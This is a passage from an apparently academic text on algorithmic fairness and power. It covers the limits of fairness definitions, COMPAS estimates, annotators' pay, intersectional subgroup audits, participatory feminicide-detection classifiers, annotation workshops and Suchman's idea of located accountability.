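This definition of fairness takes the decision-maker's goal as given. An employer who can predict productivity perfectly and hires everyone worth the wage is fair by this definition, because everyone hired from either group is productive. A tax office that could perfectly predict missing signatures would be fair in the same sense.

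Kasy and Abebe identify three limits of such definitions. The first is that they **legitimise inequality based on merit**. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 in one group and 60 in the other would do a job well. An employer who can't tell which applicants are good, but finds the average applicant worth the wage, would hire everyone. This violates predictive parity, because average merit is 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If software identified the good workers and the employer hired only them, the employer would be fair by this definition. But 60 people would lose their jobs, 40 of them from the group with fewer good workers, and nobody would have to ask why that group had fewer.

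These definitions are also **narrowly bracketed**: they ignore inequality outside the algorithm. In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, everyone in an advantaged group already has one unit of income, everyone in a disadvantaged group has none, and a job pays one unit. Half of each group are good workers. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone from the disadvantaged group but only the good workers from the advantaged one. Three-quarters of people then have one unit and a quarter have two. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only good workers and satisfies predictive parity, but a quarter of people now have nothing.

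Finally, the definitions don't account for inequality within groups. Suppose an employer's hires from group A have an average productivity of 2, and those from group B an average of 1.5. A new rule requires equal averages, so the employer stops hiring the less productive half of group B. Both averages are now 2, but nobody in group A has gained anything, and group B is more unequal than before.

Kasy and Abebe then applied their argument to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They compared its actual scores with two alternatives. In one, they lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' by a point. In the other, the scores predicted reoffending perfectly.

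| Scores | Reoffended, among those scored medium or high risk (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread of the middle half of jail times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 days |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves down the table. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles, from 12 days with the adjusted scores to about 24 with the actual scores, and hardly changes with perfect prediction, which mostly increases inequality among individuals.

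The jail times are estimates that assume a higher score is as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics. In slides for a talk on *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) call this assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration". The table therefore illustrates how fairness and equality can conflict, but it doesn't show how many days any court would have added.

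### The weights that decisions imply

Fairness and equality both concern the people an algorithm is applied to. Kasy and Abebe also ask who chose its objective, which usually depends on who owns the data and the software. They propose inferring from an organisation's decisions how much it must value different people's welfare for those decisions to make sense.

For example, a benefits office can phone a family before stopping a payment, so that the family can send in a missing document. A call costs the office $c$. It saves a family of type $x$ an average of $\Delta(x)$ euros in charges and debts. Let $\omega(x)$ be the value the office places on a euro for that family. An office trying to do the most good, after subtracting its costs, would phone if the value of the savings exceeded the cost:

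$$\omega(x)\,\Delta(x) > c$$

Dividing by $\Delta(x)$ shows that the weight $\omega(x)$ must be more than $c/\Delta(x)$ if the office phones and less if it doesn't.

Suppose a call costs €20. It saves a homeowner €40, because homeowners can cover a missed payment from savings, and it saves a tenant without savings €200. The office phones the homeowners but not the tenants. The weight it gives to a euro saved by a homeowner must be above 20/40, or 0.5, and the weight it gives to a euro saved by a tenant must be below 20/200, or 0.1. The office is acting as if a euro for a homeowner were worth more than five times as much as a euro for a tenant.

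No one at the office has to believe that homeowners matter more. The weights may reflect more frequent complaints from homeowners, or a calling list that a manager wrote years ago. Kasy and Abebe treat the weights as one measure of the social power that different people effectively have, whatever the office intends. This is useful because the calling list would be harder for an organisation to deny than a preference for homeowners.

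The calculation depends on its estimates, though. If phoning tenants required an interpreter and cost €200 a call, the office's weight on them would only have to be below 1, so it could be valuing both kinds of family equally, at 0.8 for instance. The office may also not know how much a call would help tenants, in which case the weights reflect its ignorance as much as anyone's power. That ignorance is still worth investigating, because somebody decided what the office would measure.

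Kasy and Abebe also describe how to audit a change of algorithm by its effect on inequality. The auditor first decides which outcome matters, such as debt, how to measure inequality in it, and whether to count only applicants or the whole population. She estimates how being selected affects this measure for each kind of person. She multiplies that effect by the change in the person's chance of selection, averages the results, and scales the average by the share of the population that the algorithm covers. She needs good evidence of cause and effect, ideally from an experiment, but few public agencies would randomly stop families' benefits to provide it. Evidence about the effect of phone calls would be easier to get, because the office could phone a random sample of families.

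### Pay and authority in data work

The people who label the data also have very little say in a system's goals. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) criticise researchers who blame bad labels on annotators' personal biases. These researchers assume that every item has a true label and that annotators are free to depart from it. But clients and managers usually define the categories beforehand, and annotators work at the bottom of the hierarchy.

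"Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's idea that researchers should study powerful people as well as powerless ones. Miceli and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which in 2015 cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North American users because its algorithm did not recognise their names as real. An engineer who saw this as a problem of biased data would add more Indigenous names to the training set. Miceli and colleagues consider that reasonable but insufficient, and would also ask who at Facebook decides which names are real and whether the company needs a real-name policy at all.

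Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, provide evidence about how much authority annotators have. They studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, reading 210 sets of instructions and interviewing 41 workers, six managers and eight people who commission such work. They found that clients used the instructions to impose their own ways of classifying data, mostly for profit. Annotators had no real option but to obey, because they were poor and depended on the work.

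The pay helps explain why. Miceli and Posada report that workers may earn as little as a few cents per task. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes better conditions at a company in Buenos Aires that employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. Even there, annotators earned $1.70 an hour in June 2019, the legal minimum in Argentina. On a platform that pays by the task, an annotator who stops to query an instruction loses part of her wages.

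This affects the statistics that developers use to judge their data. Suppose the newspaper instructs annotators not to count politely worded racism as abuse. Ten annotators may all disagree with this and still label such a comment "not abusive", because the client can reject their work. The soft label and the entropy are then both 0, and the developer sees perfect agreement. Methods for preserving annotators' disagreement won't help her, because the annotators never recorded any.

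These studies cover a few workplaces and don't show how much higher pay would change the labels. Annotators' own views also influence their work alongside power, as the conversation experiment with posts about immigration, religion and gender suggested. The newspaper could test how much power matters by paying a random half of its annotators for time spent questioning the instructions and guaranteeing that nobody loses work for doing so. If that half reported many more faults, the newspaper would know that the others had been keeping quiet.

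### Disparities that single comparisons hide

A power analysis can suggest which groups a system is likely to harm. A developer who then checks one trait at a time may still find nothing. Suppose that 4,000 people apply for a job, with 1,000 in each of four groups, and that a hiring model selects them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
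| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model selects 20 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white applicants, and 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. Selection rates are therefore equal when compared by race alone or by sex alone, although Black men and white women are three times as likely to be selected as Black women and white men. As in the General Motors case, considering race and sex separately hides the harm to Black women. Computer scientists call this problem fairness gerrymandering.

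Mirsch and colleagues survey several measures that would detect intersecting disadvantage. James Foulds and colleagues extended the "80 per cent rule", a guideline from American employment regulators, to combined groups. The rule says that a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. A model can pass on race or sex alone, with a ratio of 100 per cent, but fail across the four groups combining race and sex, with a ratio of 10/30, or 33 per cent. Avijit Ghosh and colleagues try to improve the result for whichever group does worst. Another measure, multicalibration, requires predicted probabilities to be accurate in every group that the developer can identify, so that in each group about 30 per cent of the people given a score of 0.3 have the predicted outcome.

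Each measure has drawbacks. Multicalibration matches the model's predictions to past outcomes, which may themselves result from discrimination, while equalising selection rates can make predictions less accurate. A comparison of eleven methods for improving fairness found that helping one group could make things worse for groups that had not been included. Some measures also give companies a reason not to collect data on small groups. Collecting more data may make a disparity easier to detect, and so make a company look less fair than a competitor that collected none.

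### Groups too small to measure

Adding more traits soon leaves too few people to count. Suppose that an auditor wants to know how a benefits model treats disabled single mothers from an ethnic minority. Women are 50 per cent of the people in her data, the minority is 4 per cent, single parents are 10 per cent and disabled people are 10 per cent. If the traits are independent, the group's share is

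$$0.5 \times 0.04 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0002$$

or 2 people in 10,000. The model can flag neither, one or both of them, so the only rates she can observe are 0, 50 and 100 per cent. If the true rate were 20 per cent and she wanted to measure it to within 5 percentage points, she would need about 250 such people, and therefore a dataset of about 1.25 million. Real traits are rarely independent. Most single parents are women, for example, so this group would be somewhat larger, but still tiny.

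The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no trait, so ten traits produce 1,024 combinations and 20 produce more than a million. An auditor who tests 1,024 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about 51 false positives even if the model treats everyone alike.

One response is to set a minimum group size, which excludes many of the people intersectional analysis was meant to include. Michael Kearns and colleagues instead multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. This makes the statistics manageable, but it means that even the worst possible treatment of 2 people in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the total.

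Others estimate results for a small group from larger groups that share some of its traits. In the hiring example, a developer with no data on Black women might start from the rate for white men, 10 per cent. She would add 20 points for being Black, the difference among men, and 20 points for being a woman, the difference among white people, and predict a rate of 50 per cent for Black women. The true rate is 10 per cent. Her method assumes that race and sex have separate effects that she can add together, which is the assumption that Crenshaw rejected.

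The philosopher Youjin Kong points out that statistics can't settle which groups to examine. A researcher can keep dividing people into smaller groups indefinitely or stop at an arbitrary point. Mirsch and colleagues suggest starting by asking who has been silenced in the particular setting and letting those people name the categories that matter to them. In the Dutch case, an auditor who knew the history of the welfare system would have had good reason to examine single mothers of Surinamese descent before hundreds of other combinations. She could have deliberately sampled more of them and interviewed some.

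### What reviews of the research found

Many researchers who use the word "intersectionality" stop at counting subgroups. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness against six themes from a book by Collins and Sirma Bilge. Of these papers, 97 per cent dealt with complexity, often by considering more demographic groups. Only 53 per cent dealt with power, even though a paper had to answer just one of several questions on a theme to count. When the researchers required three answers, the share dealing with relationality, or how social structures and categories shape one another, fell from 60 per cent to 7 per cent.

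For example, one team created an intersectional variable called "EthnicMarital" by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns. Another used software to guess employees' gender from their first names. Papers that did discuss power often treated it as something inside the AI system, as if the people who built the system had no part in that power.

Ovalle and colleagues found their 30 papers through a single search and required only one person's rating for 19 of them, so the percentages are approximate. They do not reject subgroup measures, but they recommend that researchers state the social assumptions behind their statistics and record their design choices from the start of a project. They also warn against treating a legal test such as the 80 per cent rule as proof that a system is fair.

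*A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* examines three studies in more detail, using five guidelines on matters such as history, statistical methods and transparency. One study, based on American census data, tried to learn about Black women from data on white women and Black men. It also moved people recorded under "other" races into whichever racial group their data most resembled. Another study used word statistics to analyse nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. According to the paper, neither study met any of the five guidelines overall.

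The third study, the Critical Tools workshops, did somewhat better, but the authors criticised it for not explicitly discussing social categories or how power operated in the workshop. A project can therefore avoid crude subgroup counts and still neglect much of intersectionality. Three studies are too few to show how common these faults are, and other readers might rate the studies differently.

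### Recommendations for developers

Vethman and colleagues tried to turn such criticism into advice. They collected 206 recommendations from 63 papers and grouped them under five headings: working with other disciplines, reflecting on the team's position, sharing ownership with affected communities, analysing power and social context, and questioning data and measures. They advise teams to analyse power by discussing who started the project, who will benefit, who may be harmed and who has a voice. Their advice on data includes asking whether AI suits the problem before asking how to build it.

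They discussed drafts with 27 people at a Dutch research institute. Participants thought the recommendations could help them explain these concerns to managers and funders, but some doubted that they had the authority to question a project's goal. One said that most projects try to do as much as possible with the available data, without asking whether the analysis will answer the question. Others noted that funding sometimes requires an AI solution. A developer in that position can complete a power analysis and find that she lacks the power to stop the system.

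Participants also feared getting it wrong, and one asked how anybody could check every intersection. There are too many for anyone to check, so a team that waits until it can check them all will never start. The participants had chosen to attend and all worked at the same institute. Vethman and colleagues did not test the advice with people whom algorithms had harmed, or follow a team that used it.

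### Why counting still matters

The best defence of counting errors by subgroup, which critics call too narrow, is that people in power can easily dismiss a harm that nobody has counted. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from photographs of faces. Miceli and colleagues report that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 44 times as often as lighter-skinned men. The companies responded to these findings, and when researchers later retested their products, all three made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru began with the social context and did not treat equal error rates as sufficient, since more accurate face recognition can also make surveillance more effective.

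Counting people by group also makes rules enforceable. Mirsch and colleagues criticise fixed categories at length but acknowledge that protected categories have given people a legal basis for exposing discrimination, with statistics as evidence. A regulator can order a company to explain why it selects 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another, but would struggle to enforce a general requirement to respect the complexity of people's lives.

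In the Dutch case, an auditor would need to know applicants' nationality to show that the tax office treated them differently, but the office could discriminate by nationality partly because it held that information. A separate body, such as a national statistics agency, could hold the sensitive data, match it to the tax office's decisions, and publish the rates for each group with their margins of error. The office's staff would not see any parent's nationality. For groups too small to give a reliable rate, the agency could interview parents and publish what they said alongside the figures.

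## Sharing control with the people affected

A statistics agency could check what happened to Dutch parents because the tax office had a record of each of them. Some harms leave no usable official record, so the people closest to them have to do the counting. Activists across Latin America count cases of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. They also use the word to point to the state's responsibility. Since about 2020, the research project Data Against Feminicide has built machine-learning tools with some of these activists. It is one of the longest tests of the participation Bardzell wanted, and the activists knew far more about the problem than the engineers did.

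### Why activists count killings themselves

*Data activism against feminicide* (Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio, 2023) explains how official counts of feminicide can go wrong. Some laws define the crime so narrowly that they leave out trans women or killings in public places. Officials may not investigate a death properly, or may misclassify it, particularly if the victim was trans or Indigenous. *The revolution shall not be automated* (Cruxên) reports that the research group LESFEM counted at least 1,706 feminicides in Brazil in 2023, about 235, or 16 per cent, more than the official statistics. Some of the difference may come from a broader definition, so anyone comparing the two figures has to compare the definitions too.

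Activists call the data they produce counterdata. D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022), in *Feminicide and counterdata production*, interviewed people from ten such projects in six countries and found that care, memory and justice were central to how they worked. Most activists search the news, read each article and copy the details into a spreadsheet, often as unpaid volunteers. A school nurse in Texas who runs one of these databases, Women Count USA, spends hours looking for photographs of the victims.

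The researchers first imagined software that would find cases, verify them and enter them in the database. The activists turned this down. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Catherine D'Ignazio, one of the project's leaders, recalls that the activists saw being a witness as an important part of the work. They also use different definitions of feminicide, and a fully automatic system would have had to pick one. So the project narrowed the software's job to filtering the news, and a person would decide whether each death was a feminicide. Most positionality statements don't include a changed decision like this one.

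### How the classifiers work

*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* describes how researchers and activists labelled articles in several rounds, looking for examples the model got wrong and discussing whom the word "feminicide" should include. The first English model was a logistic regression, like the newspaper's simple comment filter. The developers trained the model on about 400 articles that they and their activist partners had labelled relevant or irrelevant.

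*Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports that its model had 81 per cent accuracy and 93 per cent recall on 74 test articles. Of the model's 14 mistakes, at most five were relevant articles it missed and at least nine were false alarms. This balance probably suits people who would rather read an irrelevant article than overlook a death, although the irrelevant article may well be about another violent crime.

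The test is a poor guide to the daily workload, however. The mistakes imply that the model flagged more than a fifth of the irrelevant test articles. Women Count USA's search matches about 15,000 stories a day, so at that rate the group would receive more than 3,000 irrelevant ones. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues report in *News as Data for Activists* that, in use, the system passed on only 0.94 per cent of the stories, or about 140 a day. The test articles were presumably harder to tell apart than ordinary news, and by default the system keeps only articles that score above 0.75.

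Activists had told the researchers that reading many articles about the same death was exhausting. The system therefore groups articles by title, date and the names in them, and regularly emails each activist group a list of possible cases.

### The activists' verdict

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Each week they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing.

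| What the group recorded | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Deaths of Black women involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in a region (four groups) | 3.86 |

The alerts helped the four groups that recorded all feminicides find cases they would otherwise have missed. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported finding 38 in one week, some from sources new to her. The other three groups sometimes received no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that they lost time. Seven groups is a small sample, but the pattern is clear, and a single accuracy figure of 81 per cent would not have shown it.

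Dogan suggests several causes. Too few of the training articles may have been about Black and Indigenous women, and journalists write about these victims differently. Journalists also write about these victims less. Suppose newspapers report 90 per cent of the killings in one group and 50 per cent in another. A classifier with 93 per cent recall for both would find 84 per cent of the killings in the first group and 47 per cent in the second. Even a perfect classifier would find only 50 per cent in the second group, because newspapers did not report the rest.

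The researchers could do something about the irrelevant alerts. They built hybrid models, each of which combines two classifiers. For police killings, the first learns from all the articles to recognise police violence. The second learns only from articles about police violence, and separates feminicides from other cases. One natural way to combine them is to multiply their scores:

$$P(\text{police feminicide}) = P(\text{police violence}) \times P(\text{feminicide} \mid \text{police violence})$$

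An article about a man shot by police might score 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. An article about a woman whose husband killed her might score 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.02. An article that scores 0.9 on both gets 0.81 and passes the threshold. A single classifier trained on few examples could easily learn to flag any article about police or any article about a murdered woman.

In early evaluations, the specialised models returned a much higher fraction of relevant articles. The groups should therefore waste less time on irrelevant ones, but this doesn't show that they found more killings. Some Black and Indigenous news outlets publish on Facebook, in PDFs or only offline, where the system can't collect their stories.

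Dogan concludes that participatory methods can't fully prevent failures like this one. They did reveal it within eight weeks, because the people who could recognise the failure answered a weekly survey from the people who could fix it, a connection that airline passengers didn't have with the engineers at Leidos.

### What became of the tools

By 2022 the researchers had set up the alerts for 26 groups, and the system was processing around 100,000 stories a day. Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention* for the project describes later work with five Brazilian organisations and the start of a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya. According to Northeastern University's *Counterdata Network*, groups that track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy now also use the technology.

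The activists still depend on other people to keep the tool running. Media Cloud, the academic news archive that supplies many of the stories, had serious problems in late 2021 and early 2022. The alerts delivered nothing for more than three months, and many groups stopped using them. The servers belong to researchers at MIT and Northeastern University, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that long-term ownership and governance are unresolved. New users also rely on the Data Against Feminicide team, whose user guide asks them to email for help with setting up.

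Northeastern is also experimenting with automatic summaries. These could spare activists some distressing reading but also take away part of the witnessing they wanted to keep. Each group should probably be able to turn the summaries off.

### Annotation workshops with journalists and activists

The project next examined how journalists write about these deaths. News reports often blame the victim or treat a killing as an isolated tragedy. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) asked whether software could help, and began by building a dataset of articles labelled for harmful and constructive practices. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part.

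| Stage | People | Activity | Pay in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese, December 2024 | 50 | Labelling one to three articles each and discussing them in small groups | None |
| Spanish workshop, May 2025 | 31 | Labelling, revising the categories and imagining possible tools | 60, or 100 for facilitators |
| English workshop, July 2025 | 14 | The same | The same |
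| Labelling at home | 28 | One to 60 articles each, with a group chat and optional weekly meetings | 40, plus 50 to 150 for people who labelled more |

The people who worked at home labelled 15.5 articles each on average. That makes about 430 sets of labels, though some may be for the same article.

The researchers drafted the categories from existing guidelines for journalists. They included bad practices, such as "victim blaming," and good ones, such as explaining the legal process. Participants then changed the list. They had the researchers add photographs to the task, and they pointed out that Spanish-language reports often use the passive voice to excuse the killer.

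One group discussed a Cuban report that said a young woman's former husband had struck her several times with a machete. A participant had labelled this detail sensationalism. Another said that when a killing happens in a poor community, naming such a weapon portrays the people who live there as violent, and that reporters treat guns differently. The first participant agreed and proposed widening the category of "othering" to cover details like this. An annotator who reflects on her own position, as in the studies of reflexive annotation, can bring out what she already knows, but she is less likely to think of what someone from another country knows about the implications of mentioning a machete.

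### Bounded context and tactical consensus

At first the researchers wanted one set of categories for everyone. In Spanish translation, the example "passionate outburst" came across as "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of the crime. Instead of taking a vote, the researchers decided that context needed limits, or "bounding", and held each of the next workshops in a single language.

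This worked better in Spanish than in English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America and could work in groups by country or region, and they agreed on a working set of categories. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and English was a second language for most of them. Their discussions were interesting but hard to turn into common categories. A participant from Egypt warned that English-language reports of feminicide there are usually more progressive than Arabic ones, so an English dataset would misrepresent the region's press. Gao and colleagues conclude that for news articles, experience of a place matters more than a shared language.

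They call the result a tactical consensus, "a practical agreement, collectively negotiated" that gives a particular technology the consistent labels it needs. Nobody has to believe the categories are correct everywhere. Majority vote also produces consistent labels, but it would override the three annotators who found the newspaper comment harmful. In a workshop, all ten would talk before labeling anything and might rewrite the definition of "harmful."

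The researchers acknowledge that agreement can hide differences of power, and that people who want to finish a task may go along with something they dislike. These participants already shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier. A workshop of police officers and activists, or of editors and the families they write about, would be a harder test. The researchers also decided where to draw the boundaries. Portuguese speakers, about four of the 50 people at the first workshop, still had no workshop of their own because the team was unsure it could manage a third.

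Keeping each person's original labels next to the agreed definitions is a sensible precaution. At the end of the labelling, two participants asked to study the disagreements, so the consensus evidently hadn't settled everything for them.

In a feedback survey, every respondent agreed that they had learned something relevant to their own work. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show whether the discussions improved the labels. To test that, the researchers could give the same articles to annotators with similar backgrounds who work alone, then ask journalists and activists who took no part to judge both sets of labels without knowing which is which.

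### Paying people and treating them as partners

The researchers compromised on a flat payment of $40, with extra tiers for people who labelled more articles. They did not want to rely on free labour from activists, who already do a great deal of it, but paying for each article would have rewarded speed and turned collaborators into pieceworkers. Someone who labelled one article received $40, while someone who labelled 60 received at most $190, or about $3.17 an article. At 15 minutes an article, the most committed annotators earned less than $13 an hour.

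The researchers considered asking participants how payment should work, but decided against it because they thought it would burden people with a question they couldn't really influence, given the budget and the universities' rules. That reason is understandable, but almost any employer could give it. The researchers could have published the budget and the constraints and let participants choose between two or three payment schemes. The universities also had little support for international payments, so some participants were paid late and researchers had to advance the money themselves.

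Participants were mostly positive about the payments, although the researchers note that unhappy people may have kept quiet. Many also wanted other benefits, such as training, mentoring and public credit. The researchers thank participants by name in the paper.

Gao and colleagues argue that more participation isn't always better. Reading about murdered women is hard, and many people who attended the workshops chose not to label articles afterwards. The researchers therefore recommend offering several levels of involvement. This seems right, provided the important decisions aren't available only to those with the most free time.

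### AymurAI, a tool inside the courts

Activists who work from news reports can't see what happens in court, and Latin American courts publish little about how they handle gender-based violence. The feminist organisation DataGénero developed AymurAI, a prototype for a criminal court in Buenos Aires, to try to get this information from the courts themselves. The original plan also included court officials in Mexico. Marianela Ciolfi Felice and colleagues reflect on the project in *Doing the Feminist Work in AI* (2025). The developers believe the courts' secrecy discourages people from reporting gender-based violence.

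The software is semi-automated: it picks out details from a ruling for an anonymised dataset, and court staff remain part of the process. As in the feminicide project, the developers chose a tool that helps people record information and leaves judgement about the case to someone else.

Working inside a public institution gives the developers access to documents that activists outside could not get, but it also gives the court a veto. Judges who are proud of their court's record have good reasons to cooperate, and those whose rulings would look bad can decline, so the published data will come from the more willing courts. The dataset also can't include women who never reported the violence. The women in the rulings went to court for protection, not to contribute to a dataset, so the project needs some way for them or their representatives to object to what it publishes.

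### Whether data work can be reparative

Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, builds datasets about online abuse with people who have experienced it or who help those who have. For *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed Tattle's work for eight months and interviewed 12 contributors and staff. Chandhiramowuli also helped Tattle design one of the projects, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

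One dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Contributors from four feminist media organisations added words and recorded how severe each was, whether people use it casually, and what makes it harmful. The word list behind the C4 filter had no such information. A developer with Tattle's notes could at least treat a casual insult differently from a caste slur.

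The other dataset has 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely when the subject is hate or sex-related crimes. ML Commons, an industry and academic consortium, paid for it as part of a safety benchmark. Tattle brought together 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, who wrote the prompts in six 90-minute workshops. Tattle chose hate as the first subject, and the group then chose sex-related crimes as the second.

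Chandhiramowuli and colleagues ask whether such work can repair anything. They draw on the philosopher Margaret Walker, who argues that repair requires those responsible to acknowledge the wrong and accept that they owe the victim something. By that standard, a better list of slurs isn't reparation, because the platforms that neglected abuse in Indian languages have acknowledged nothing and the people who suffered it are doing the work. The researchers leave the question open and concentrate on what contributors are owed. A minimum wage seems too little for expertise that nobody else has, but it is hard to say what would be enough. It is also unclear what rights contributors keep over a dataset, and whether Tattle owns it or only looks after it for them.

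If a company used the slur list to generate abuse, or sold a product built on it, the contributors could only complain to Tattle unless they had a legal right to object.

### Participation-washing

The organisers of all these projects took participation seriously. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that many others would not. They use "participation-washing" to mean involving people in a way that makes a system look legitimate without giving them real power over it. They also point out that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation, much of it unpaid or unnoticed. Someone who picks out traffic lights to prove to a website that she is human may be labelling training data, but she has no say in what the data is for. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise participation as work, and to make it long-lasting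 and specific to its context.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) examines how much power participants have in AI design projects, drawing on published projects and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. Its framework has four levels of participation: developers can consult people, include them, collaborate with them, or let them own the project. Most projects were closer to consultation than to ownership. Participants typically commented on a design or supplied preferences after someone else had chosen the problem, and few could decide whether the system should exist.

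Consultation can be genuine even when its scope is small, as when a benefits office asks claimants which words in a letter confuse them and then changes those words. Describing this as letting claimants design the benefits system would be participation-washing.

One way to tell whether participants had real control is to ask what they rejected. The feminicide activists rejected full automation, and the first annotation workshop led the researchers to abandon a single set of categories. If organisers can't name a similar example, either their plan already matched what participants wanted or they didn't let participants change much. Organisers could fake a rejection by offering a bad option for participants to turn down, so it also matters whether the organisers had wanted the rejected plan.

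### Participation in foundation models

The feminicide classifiers had one purpose and a few dozen groups of users. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), co-written by Harini Suresh, who also worked on the classifiers, explains why their participatory approach doesn't transfer easily to foundation models. Participatory methods depend on context, and a foundation model is used in far too many contexts for the people it affects to discuss, even if a company could bring them all together.

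Companies have tried asking the public for general rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The voters influenced the rules, but the company decided what to ask them, how to turn their votes into training data, and whether customers would ever use the model. A rule general enough for everyone to vote on is also unlikely to help with specific questions, such as whether a news report should mention a machete.

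Suresh and colleagues propose adding participation at two levels above the foundation. At the first, the "subfloor", people in one field, such as journalism or clinical care, develop shared tools, standards and rules, which a small organisation could then use instead of developing its own. At the second, the "surface", people shape one application, such as a particular newspaper's comment filter.

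Data Against Feminicide already provides common software that each group adapts to its own search. A language model could now give these groups more control over the labels. An Indigenous women's group could tell the model in a paragraph which deaths it records, just as the newspaper's editors could describe abuse in their instructions. The small classifier could cut 15,000 stories to 140, and the language model could read only those, but it would then have no chance to find deaths in the stories the classifier had wrongly excluded.

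The group would also depend on the model's supplier, which might make the model refuse to read violent material. A model with downloadable weights would remove this dependence, but someone would have to run it. The subfloor also gives people no power over the foundation model's training data, unless organisations in a field are large enough to bargain collectively with the company that makes the model.

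### Who could change what

Three decisions matter most in these cases: what the system is for, how people label the data, and whether anyone uses the result.

| Project | Goal | Labels | Decision to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminicide email alerts | Activists and researchers together | Activists and researchers, with a person judging each case | Each group for itself, though researchers run the servers |
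| News annotation workshops | Researchers at first, then open to participants | Participants proposed changes and researchers combined them | Undecided |
| AymurAI | Developers, with the court's agreement | Developers and court staff | The court |
| Tattle's Hindi prompts | ML Commons and Tattle, with a collective choice of the second subject | Contributors | ML Commons and the companies that use the benchmark |
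| Public vote on chatbot rules | Anthropic and its partner | Voters supplied principles, which Anthropic applied | Anthropic |

Organisers share control over labels most readily, perhaps because they give up the least by doing so. A company can accept every change that annotators propose to its label categories and still launch a product they all oppose.

The email alerts come closest to shared control of all three decisions, but the activists have an unusual advantage because they are the tool's users, and a group that dislikes it can stop using it. A claimant can't stop a benefits office from scoring her. The alerts also affect victims' families. A mother might not want her daughter's death in a public database, but she has no vote. Sharing control with an organisation that represents the people affected is often the only practical option, but designers should still ask whom it might not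 represent.

The researchers and activists also wanted roughly the same thing. In the Dutch benefits scandal, parents and ministers wanted different things, and workshops would have done little to change that. Where interests conflict, participants need a power that organisers can't take back when it becomes inconvenient. The national newspaper, for example, could give a panel of readers, including some from the groups that receive most abuse, the right to see a sample of the delayed comments every month and to suspend the filter. It would have to pay the panel members, and write this right to suspend the filter into its published rules before the launch. The editors could restart the filter only after the panel had agreed to a change, or after a fixed period in which moderators read the comments without it.

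## Holding designers accountable across the supply chain

A readers' panel can suspend a newspaper's filter, but it has no authority over the company that trained the underlying model or whoever gathered the training text. In *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (2000), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman draws on twenty years inside a multinational technology company to ask what designers owe people they never meet.

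### Located accountability

Suchman criticises what she calls "design from nowhere". Designers who work this way decide what is wrong with the world, present themselves as the people to fix it, and deliver a product to users they picture only in general terms. Their employer wants a product it can separate from where it was made and sell everywhere. The designers lose sight of their own part in the product's effects, and when it harms someone, nobody can say which of them is responsible.

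She also describes a "detached intimacy" among engineers, who are close to their colleagues, profession and employer but cut off from outsiders who might seriously challenge their work. Under these conditions, an engineer can work conscientiously for years while answering only to her manager.

Suchman's alternative is located accountability. Haraway wrote that people who accept that they see from a particular place can become answerable for what they learn to see, and Suchman adds "for what we learn how to build". Suchman concedes that in one sense nobody in a large company is responsible for what everyone produces together, and she thinks designers' control over technology is an illusion. So designers have to know where they stand among the people who make, sell, install and use the system, and answer to those people for their own part rather than for every consequence. Their part includes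 what they built, whom they listened to and what they told the next person in the chain.

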